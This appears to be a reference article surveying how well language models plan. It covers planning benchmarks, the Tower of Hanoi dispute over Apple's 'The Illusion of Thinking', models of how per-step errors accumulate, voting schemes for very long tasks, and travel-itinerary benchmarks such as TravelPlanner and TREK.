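Running GPT-5 on both versions of the tasks cost about $100, or 14 cents per task, and running DeepSeek R1 cost about $9. GPT-5 cost about a third as much per task as o1-preview did on PlanBench. LAMA needed one processor core and no more memory than an ordinary laptop has, while Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Such a machine serves many users at once, so the gap per task is smaller than these figures suggest, but they still put it at orders of magnitude.

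The test accepted any valid plan, however long, which makes some types of task much easier than they sound. A Blocksworld solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, using at most four actions per block. Finding the shortest plan is far harder, and the totals don't measure whether a solver can do it.

Language models also don't offer a planner's guarantees. The plan validator VAL can detect a faulty plan, but it can't supply a correct one or determine whether one exists.

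### An earlier and less favourable result

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models on 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The planning program Fast Downward solved 97.9% of them. The best language models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, each solved 63.4%.

| Type | Average planner plan | Fast Downward | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) |
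|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 10 actions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks | 27 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | 40 | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Barman | 99 | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| Tidybot | 40 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

This study ran Fast Downward in a configuration based on LAMA, so almost the same planner scored 98% here and 57% in the later study. This study's older problems are easy for planners, which leaves the models little room to do better than the planner. The models were also older, released between June 2024 and February 2025.

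Plan length explains some of the models' failures but not all. In Barman, a robot that can hold one object in each hand mixes drinks. The task needs about 99 actions, and o1 averaged 45 legal ones before its first mistake. In Tidybot, robots with limited reach tidy a house laid out on a grid, where objects block one another. Its plans are no longer than Satellite's, yet each model solved only one Tidybot problem in 19.

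Other details of the study may have raised or lowered the scores. The old problems have been public for years, and Goebel and Zips suspect that the models had seen the elevator puzzle in training, because even models without hidden reasoning did well on it. But the prompt required a justification and a confirmation for every action, which made the replies much longer, and two Gemini models sometimes hit their output limit before producing a plan.

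### Component skills in ACPBench Hard

Checking only whether a whole plan is valid does not show which skill was missing. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which the IBM researchers published at the ICLR conference in 2026, separately tests eight things that a planner has to work out. Its 1,040 questions come from 13 types of planning problem, and a program marks the answers.

The delivery puzzle from the start of this reference, with a truck and a package in Paris and London as the destination, can illustrate the skills. The last two columns show how GPT-4o, which does no hidden reasoning, and o1-preview scored on the real questions:

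| Skill | Correct answer in the delivery puzzle | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | Load the package; drive to London | 25% | 44% |
| State what an action changes | Loading puts the package in the truck and takes it off the street in Paris | 78% | 89% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | The truck is in the package | 32% | 66% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | Drive from Paris to Paris | 1% | 12% |
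| Name a fact that every plan must make true on the way | The package is in the truck | 29% | 56% |
| Choose an action that brings the goal one step closer | Load the package | 55% | 80% |
| Find the first impossible action in a faulty plan | "Load", in the plan drive, load, unload | 62% | 26% |
| Remove needless actions from a plan | Cut a trip to London and back made before loading | 54% | 46% |

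On the seven skills other than stating what an action changes, the 15 models produced only six scores above 65%, all from reasoning models. Kokel and colleagues concluded that even frontier models had "a long way to go" before they could plan reliably. They added that the models could not even identify which actions were possible in a given state.

The second conclusion depends heavily on how answers were scored. A model got credit on that question only if its list exactly matched the full set. Suppose a state has eight possible actions and a model has a 90% chance of spotting each one. It would list all eight only 43% of the time, about what o1-preview scored. With credit for partial lists, o1-preview rose from 44% to 57%, and Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, rose from 10% to 38%. The reason for the strict rule is that a planner that misses actions can miss solutions, and one that invents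 actions can return plans that don't work.

o1-preview's 26% at finding the first impossible action is also misleading. In 86% of its wrong answers it was off by exactly one position, which looks more like a counting problem than a failure to understand the plan.

The limit on output length is a bigger concern. Kokel and colleagues capped replies at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT OSS 20B and 120B, far below the 25,000 that OpenAI recommends. DeepSeek R1 did worse on six of the eight skills than DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model trained from the same base. GPT OSS 120B scored 78% at choosing a useful action and 0% at listing the possible actions. Replies cut off before the answer would produce such results, though the paper does not report how often this happened. The paper's "frontier" models date from 2024 and 2025, so its scores do not show how well the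 models of late 2026 plan.

### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the same 1,040 questions to test whether planning is one ability or several. They tested open-weight models from three families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model answered directly, then with long written reasoning, and then inside an agent program that let it keep notes in files. For reasoning models, the cap on written reasoning was 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, far higher than before.

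The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With a single ability θ and difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The version that fitted best has two abilities and multiplies the chances:

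*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

In this model, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other, because the chance of success is the product of two factors. If the factors are 95% and 10%, the chance of success is 9.5%, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise it only to 10%. A version that let the abilities compensate for each other fitted worse than one with a single ability, once the team penalised its extra parameters.

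The team distinguishes operational reasoning from structural enumeration, the ability to reason about everything that could ever happen. Operational reasoning matters most for listing possible actions, stating what an action changes and finding the fault in a plan, which all concern one step at a time. Structural enumeration matters most for naming impossible facts, impossible actions and facts that every plan must make true.

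Only operational reasoning improved clearly. It was much higher in larger models, and long written reasoning raised it by 1.81 units on the θ scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 86%. For structural enumeration, model size made almost no difference, long written reasoning lowered the estimate by 0.39, and keeping notes in files lowered it by 1.19.

To test this interpretation, the team gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the facts that could become true. Its score at naming an impossible fact rose from 55% to 70%, while a list with deliberate errors reduced the score by 23 points. The model was much worse at producing such a list than at using one. It scored 35% when it had to write a program to compute the list, mostly because the program described the puzzle wrongly.

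The support is weaker for the other two structural skills. With the complete list, the score for naming a fact that every plan must make true was 52%, compared with 54% for ordinary written working. The score for naming an impossible action rose only from 7% to 10%. Nearly every model scored close to zero on that last skill, which leaves little room to measure improvement with size. Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models, and they accept that larger systems might behave differently.

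### Reachability questions for stronger models

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, September 2026) tested frontier models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A transition fires by taking tokens from some places and putting tokens in others, and it can fire only if its input places hold enough, so it works like an action with conditions and effects. The questions include how many different states the net can reach within a set number of firings, and whether a particular transition can ever fire, which is close to asking whether an action can ever become possible.

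These are scores on the hardest of three levels, where random guessing gives about 25%:

| Model | Medium effort | High effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 28.0% | 34.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored barely above chance at medium effort but answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly at the highest setting. Working longer can improve reasoning about what a system could ever do, at least in some models. Claude Opus 5 stopped improving early as effort increased, and Grok 4.6 improved only slightly.

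These averages cover several kinds of question. Across models, longer working was most strongly linked to correct answers on questions about a limited number of steps, such as counting the states within reach. The link was weaker on questions with no step limit, such as whether a transition can ever fire. These questions are also the most similar to the ACPBench Hard task that nearly every model failed, but in PetriBench they have yes-or-no answers, which is easier than finding an impossible action unaided.

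## Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Long plans caused many of the failures on the competition tasks, but those plans were usually complicated too. Tower of Hanoi has a long but very simple solution, so it can test the effect of length almost by itself. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models solved the puzzle with a few disks and failed every time with a few more. They took this as a sign of a fundamental limit, and the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the result. Critics replied that the experiment made unreasonable demands, some of which were literally impossible to meet.

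### The puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move *n* disks, first move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, this takes seven moves:

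| Move | Disk | First peg | Second peg | Third peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | | | 3, 2, 1 |

If M(*n*) is the number of moves for *n* disks, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can move only when all the others are together on one peg, and moving them there, then later back on top of the largest disk, takes at least M(*n* − 1) moves each time. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

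A player can solve the puzzle without recursion by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it on the turns in between. The hard part is doing this a thousand times without a mistake.

### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make larger or smaller at will:

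| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row with one empty square, by sliding forward or jumping over one piece of the other colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
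| Blocksworld | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, in an alternating order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

*The Illusion of Thinking* mainly compared models with and without reasoning. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek R1 against DeepSeek V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort levels. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with output capped at 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the listed moves and accepted any valid solution, not only the shortest.

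On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero, even when the non-reasoning models got extra attempts to match the reasoning models' token use.

Accuracy fell steeply between the second range and the third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. R1 solved eight disks in 18% of attempts and never solved nine. On the other puzzles, the models failed at much shorter solution lengths. Most models failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, and Claude usually made its first illegal crossing by the fourth trip.

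The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter at about the size where accuracy hit zero, although they had most of their token allowance left. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often reached a correct solution early and then went on trying wrong ones.

The team thought its most surprising result was that supplying the algorithm did not help. When they added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks. Pseudocode did not help with Checker Jumping either, but there it described only a general search that tries each possible move and backs up if it leads nowhere. The model still had to find the right moves, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about following instructions, and the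 Tower of Hanoi result is much better evidence.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They acknowledged that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Alex Lawsen (2025) replied on 10 June in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* with two main objections, one of which was about length. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the cap. Towers of 13 or more disks were therefore unsolvable in the format Apple required. Lawsen added that models sometimes stopped on purpose, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

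This objection holds for the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those above 12 disks from their revised paper. It does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Deliberate stopping does not explain it either, because the moves in a shortened answer would still be legal. Apple's simulator usually found an illegal move at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

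The other objection concerned River Crossing. The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with a two-person boat and up to five with a three-person boat. Apple used a three-person boat for every size above three pairs, so the cases with six or more were impossible, and a model scored zero on them even if it correctly replied that they had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too, but they did not call them unsolvable, writing instead that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway.

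Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" but no figures, and acknowledged running too few trials for a firm result. The test shows that the models could produce the algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry out its steps, which is what Apple had measured.

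### A joke that people cited

According to a footnote in the comment, Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the River Crossing mistake, while Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen wanted to list Claude as first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it.

The comment spread widely as a refutation of Apple's paper. The Decoder reported that Lawsen then explained it was a joke full of errors and called its popularity "kind of scary". *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen as saying the comment was intended to be "obvious satire". A researcher had told Lawsen that reviewers regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality. One of the errors was in the length argument, which at first assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected it after readers objected.

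People continued to treat the comment as ordinary research. In a write-up of a journal club's discussion, Shin (2025) attributed the comment to Anthropic researchers, then added a correction in November after someone at Anthropic got in touch. In March 2026, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a paper on long procedures, still cited the programming test as evidence and described the program as Python.

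In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Apple's study and called the reply an "error-ridden joke". The reply was written as a joke, but its River Crossing objection is still valid because it rests on a mathematical result that anyone can check.

Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave a more serious reply in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He argued that models showed good judgement by writing less working, because a model that can't reliably list thousands of moves does better to look for a shortcut. This is plausible for 15 disks but less convincing for eight or nine, where a model with a correct method should have been able to finish within 64,000 tokens.

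### A second attempt at the same puzzles

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two most disputed tests with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To test whether output limits explained the failures, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

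Two copies of the model working together did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal.

The results on River Crossing were very different. Once the team used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This case is long but simple, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Every actor then travels with the right agent, which never breaks the rule. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, the most pairs that boat can handle. The model often failed on it, as very few sequences of crossings work.

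The Tower of Hanoi result held up in the re-run, and the output cap cannot be its only cause. Apple's River Crossing result did not carry over to this model, which had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple used for three pairs. The re-run did not test the older models, so it can't show whether Apple's figures for them were wrong.

The stepwise test also has a weakness. Working out how to continue from a half-finished tower is harder than carrying on with a method already begun, so breaking up the task may have offset some of its own benefit. In the experiments where models succeeded one move at a time, every prompt included the strategy.

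### How small errors add up

A model that makes rare, independent mistakes will often fail long puzzles even if its method is correct. If its accuracy per move is *p*, its chance of getting *s* moves right in a row is *p*ˢ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model gets all 1,023 moves for ten disks right about 36% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
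| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0 | 2% | 66% |

This arithmetic can make accuracy appear to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the chance of success is roughly squared. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it falls from 77% with eight disks to 60%, 36%, 13% and then 2% with twelve.

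R1's scores fit this account. The model solved eight disks 18% of the time, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move and predicts a 3% success rate with nine. At that rate, it would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. Apple's finding that the algorithm did not help also fits, because the algorithm specifies the correct moves but doesn't prevent errors in carrying them out.

Shojaee and colleagues reject this explanation. They reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random choice does not cause the errors, but errors could still accumulate because the most likely token can be wrong. There is also only one Tower of Hanoi problem of each size, and attempts at the same problem are nearly identical at temperature zero, so the 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one.

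### Errors that depend on one another

Other figures from Apple's study do contradict a fixed error rate. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it solved it almost every time. With 12 disks, its first mistake typically came before move 50, so it was evidently making more mistakes per move on larger towers.

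Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula *p*ˢ fitted their measurements poorly. They propose a different source of error, in attention, the mechanism by which a language model determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. A long list of moves is full of nearly identical tokens, and the model gives a little weight to the wrong ones. These small errors build up over the text, and the model picks a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Errors at different steps are therefore related. Their formula for the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise level, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. For *q* = 2 it simplifies to

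*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

To see how this differs from the simple arithmetic, suppose that both formulas give 50% at 255 moves:

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating noise (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

The noise formula gives near-perfect results on short tasks followed by a steeper fall, which is closer to Claude's pattern.

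Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first *c* moves of the ten-disk solution and numbered the disks at random so that a memorised list would be useless. The prompt also gave a rule for choosing the disk, which is the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, when the move number is written in binary. Move 6 is 110, so disk 2 moves, as in the table for three disks. Every model's accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, following the predicted curve. They conclude that small errors had accumulated and reasoning had not collapsed, though whether a model that can't carry out a known rule is reasoning well is a separate question.

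The fit is limited evidence for their account, because many formulas with two adjustable numbers can follow a smooth decline, and a variant with a different assumption about how noise grows fitted about as well. Their formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt forced the model to use one method throughout, so the model had probably been switching methods between short and long numbers. The best evidence for the attention explanation comes from a prompt that had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, which makes it easier to attend to the right one. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

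The eight-disk barrier was observed in models released by mid-2025. Corrêa and colleagues recorded valid competition plans of more than 500 actions, about twice the length of the eight-disk solution. The puzzles differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some later models make far fewer mistakes per step.

### A million moves without a mistake

If a model makes occasional errors and each step can be handled separately, an independent check of each step can catch most of them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used this idea to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without hidden reasoning, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

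The system makes a new call to the model for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which a conventional program passes to the next call. The model never sees the long history of earlier moves, so that history can't distract it.

For each move, the program asks the model repeatedly until one answer has three more votes than any other. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. Take any series of votes that ends with the wrong answer three ahead, and swap every vote. The result is a series that ends with the right answer three ahead. The winner has exactly three more votes than the loser in both, so the series in which the wrong answer wins is less likely by a factor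 of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³. For a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer therefore wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per call, which is about what GPT-4.1 mini managed, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect million moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 0 |
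| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Most moves needed only three calls to reach the required lead of three, so the whole solution took a little over three million calls. The required lead grows logarithmically with the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more calls per move.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake on some positions every time, the votes will agree on a wrong move. To reduce this risk, the program threw away any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. In the team's tests, the error rate jumped to around 10% once a reply passed about 700 tokens, because a model that wrote that much about such a simple move had usually become confused. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce. Even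 with them, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, because they estimated that it would cost far less in total than o3-mini, which made the fewest errors per move in a trial of several models. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate did not rise with the number of disks, whereas Claude's had risen in Apple's test, which required one long answer. This is good evidence that Claude's errors there came from writing out the whole solution in a single answer.

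The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, and an ordinary program tracked the position and counted the votes, so the result does not show that a language model can plan a million moves. The team acknowledges this and distinguishes carrying out instructions from having insights. A program of a few lines could print the same list of moves almost instantly, so the experiment matters only for long tasks that ordinary code cannot do.

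### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, giving the models the best strategy and having them make one move per call, with voting, but it soon failed. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was similar across moves and never above 8%. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

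Voting lowers accuracy on moves where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors all agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer even more likely to win.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model predict the next eight moves whenever its first votes disagreed. A wrong move often causes visible trouble a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The program then holds the vote among these longer predictions, some of them starting one move earlier. These are o4-mini's success rates on the whole puzzle:

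| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 at low effort had the same problem at larger sizes, but longer puzzles were not always harder for it. With voting, it solved the puzzle 96% of the time with 16 checkers of each colour and never with 15, although the larger puzzle takes 33 more moves. Different models also struggled with different moves, so the moves were probably not inherently hard, and combining votes from several models might get past them. A model's average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to whether it will finish a long procedure, since one step that it usually gets wrong is enough to stop it.

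## Travel itineraries in TravelPlanner and TREK

One unmet requirement can ruin a travel itinerary. A week's holiday may involve only a few dozen bookings, but the dates, rooms, prices and connections all have to be right at once. The benchmarks TravelPlanner (2024) and TREK (2026) count an itinerary as a success only if it meets every requirement that applies to it.

### How many requirements become one result

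If an itinerary has ten independent requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get 95% of whole plans right, it would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

Independence means that meeting one requirement makes a plan neither more nor less likely to meet the others. Without that assumption, the same ten 95% rates could produce an overall pass rate anywhere from 50%, if no plan had two faults, to 95%, if all the faults fell in the same plans. In real itineraries, one fault can make another more or less likely. A plan with no hotel fails the room, minimum-stay and completeness requirements at once, but switching to a hotel that accepts pets can fix one fault and push the trip over budget.

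The pass rate for whole plans can't exceed the pass rate for the requirement a model meets least often. A model that meets nine requirements every time and the tenth 30% of the time gets at most 30% of its plans right.

### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips that last three, five or seven days and visit one to three US cities. The model uses six search tools to look up flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay in a fixed database of nearly four million records. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so all of them can be solved. The researchers based each budget on the cost of the student's plan, because looser budgets would have made the task easier.

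A plan has to meet eight "commonsense" requirements, which the request doesn't mention, and a few "hard constraints", which it does. There are five types of hard constraint, but no request has more than four. Despite the names, a plan must meet both groups to pass. The right-hand column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo met each requirement on the most demanding requests when the team supplied all the travel information:

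| Requirement | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | |
| Everything in the plan exists in the database | 79% |
| No key details are missing | 96% |
| Each day's activities are in that day's city | 82% |
| The order of cities makes sense | 99% |
| No restaurant appears twice | 88% |
| No attraction appears twice | 100% |
| Transport choices don't conflict, such as flying and driving one's own car | 88% |
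| Each stay is as long as the accommodation's minimum | 30% |
| *Stated in the request* | |
| Budget | 25% |
| House rules, such as allowing pets | 44% |
| Type of room | 57% |
| Cuisine | 47% |
| Transport, such as no flights | 78% |
| **Whole plan** | **2%** |

Over the 1,000 requests in the test set, GPT-4 Turbo met 80.6% of the individual commonsense requirements, but it met all eight in only 15.2% of plans. If its mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 12%, based on multiplying the separate rates at each of three difficulty levels and averaging the results. The mistakes therefore clustered only slightly in the same plans. The minimum-stay requirement lowered the 15.2% figure most, since the model met it in only about a third of its plans.

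The whole-plan pass rate was 4.4% with the information supplied and 0.6% when GPT-4 Turbo had to search for it. The other four models produced no passing plans in that mode. The agents often repeated failed searches, for example with the wrong dates. On three-day trips, GPT-4 Turbo recorded an average of 0.7 flight searches, while the reference plans needed two. It then left details out or invented them. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a paper on a travel-planning system, a plan with a missing or invented detail automatically fails all the hard constraints too under TravelPlanner's marking.

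Xie and colleagues also ran a simple program that always picked the cheapest option. It met all the stated needs in 31.8% of test plans, against 23.1% for GPT-4 Turbo when given the information, but every plan broke at least one commonsense rule, so none passed overall. They suggested that models struggled with budgets and minimum stays because they write a plan from start to finish and cannot compare several continuations. They recommended adding methods such as backtracking, which reasoning models later learned in training.

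### Later models working alone

Later models have done much better than GPT-4 Turbo, although the published scores come from different set-ups. The Decoder's *Even OpenAI's o1-preview fails at travel planning*, an article about a study by Fudan University and others, gives scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview but not whether the models had to search. Among models without a planning system around them, GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 tuned for conversation, has the highest score, according to Wizwand's results tracker, *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*.

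| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Searches for information | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Information supplied | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | 7.8% |
| o1-preview | Not stated | 15.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | Prompted for a plan directly | 38.7% |
| GPT-5-Chat | Prompted to reason step by step | 39.5% |

The jump to GPT-5-Chat is only a rough guide to progress because Wizwand does not define its "Pass@1" measure, which may differ from Xie and colleagues' whole-plan rate.

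There appears to be no published TravelPlanner score for a model released in 2026 and tested without an added planning system. Researchers now use the benchmark mainly to show that such systems help, and they often build them on cheaper or older models. The best available figure for a model on its own is therefore GPT-5-Chat's 39%, which is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

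### Systems that add stages and checks

Chen, Suleiman and Chen (2026), in *TriFlow*, reached 91.1% on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests with GPT-4o, a model that scored 7.8% alone. Their system splits the work into three stages:

1. **Retrieval.** The model turns the request into a structured list of requirements. Search modules fetch the relevant flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and checks remove duplicates and records with inconsistent prices or times.
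2. **Planning.** The system fixes the order of the cities and the days in each, then fills in transport, rooms, meals and activities. The model suggests each choice and a validator checks it. Later choices may not break a requirement that the plan already meets.
3. **Governance.** The system reports on budget, timing and preferences, and the model proposes repairs, such as a cheaper hotel. The system accepts a repair only if the plan still meets its requirements, and it stops after at most eight rounds.

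TriFlow's stages take over most of the bookkeeping that GPT-4 Turbo did badly. On the most demanding requests, TriFlow met the budget 95% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4 Turbo. Its weakness is the rule against breaking earlier decisions, because some faults can be fixed only by changing an earlier decision. This may be one reason its pass rate fell from 96.7% on easy requests to 80% on the most demanding ones.

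In another approach, the model translates the request into formal constraints and a solver does the search. The *TriFlow* paper lists one such system, FormalVerify, at 93.3%, though it took about 246 seconds per request, compared with 23 for TriFlow.

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) includes results for llm-rwplanning, a system that uses a solver. It met each of the eight commonsense requirements in exactly 90% of cases, and all eight together in 90% too. If failures on each requirement were independent, it would have met all eight in 43% of cases. The rates are identical because the system returns a plan only if it meets all eight requirements, and otherwise returns nothing. This is also better for a traveller, who can notice a missing plan far more easily than a hidden fault in one. The system's final pass rate was 85%, because some of the plans it returned still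 broke a requirement stated in the request.

Behavior Forest gives transport, accommodation, dining and attractions separate decision procedures that share one budget. It passed 91.7% of validation requests when it had to search for information and 94.4% when the information was supplied. The experiments used older models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-3.5.

These scores show that a modest model inside a good system can plan trips that it can't plan alone. They are less reliable for predicting how well the system would plan real trips, because TravelPlanner's thirteen requirements have been public since 2024 and designers can build checks for them. A real traveller may have a requirement that no one has written a check for. On ChinaTravel, a similar benchmark of trips in China, Behavior Forest passed 85% of the easy requests but 69% of the hardest.

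### TREK

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with search tools but without a system of this kind. Its 800 tasks use real cities but invented flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Of these tasks, 533 have a solution and 267 are impossible by design. A third of the impossible ones name a place that doesn't exist, a third need a direct flight that no airline in the database offers, and a third have a budget below the lowest possible cost.

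A program scores every TREK answer by fixed rules, without a language model as judge. In TravelPlanner, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo first converts each written plan into a structured form, which can introduce errors. Qi and colleagues supply each TREK task with a reference answer that gets full marks, so a perfect score is possible. Fifteen people rated the realism of the reference itineraries 4.25 out of 5 on average.

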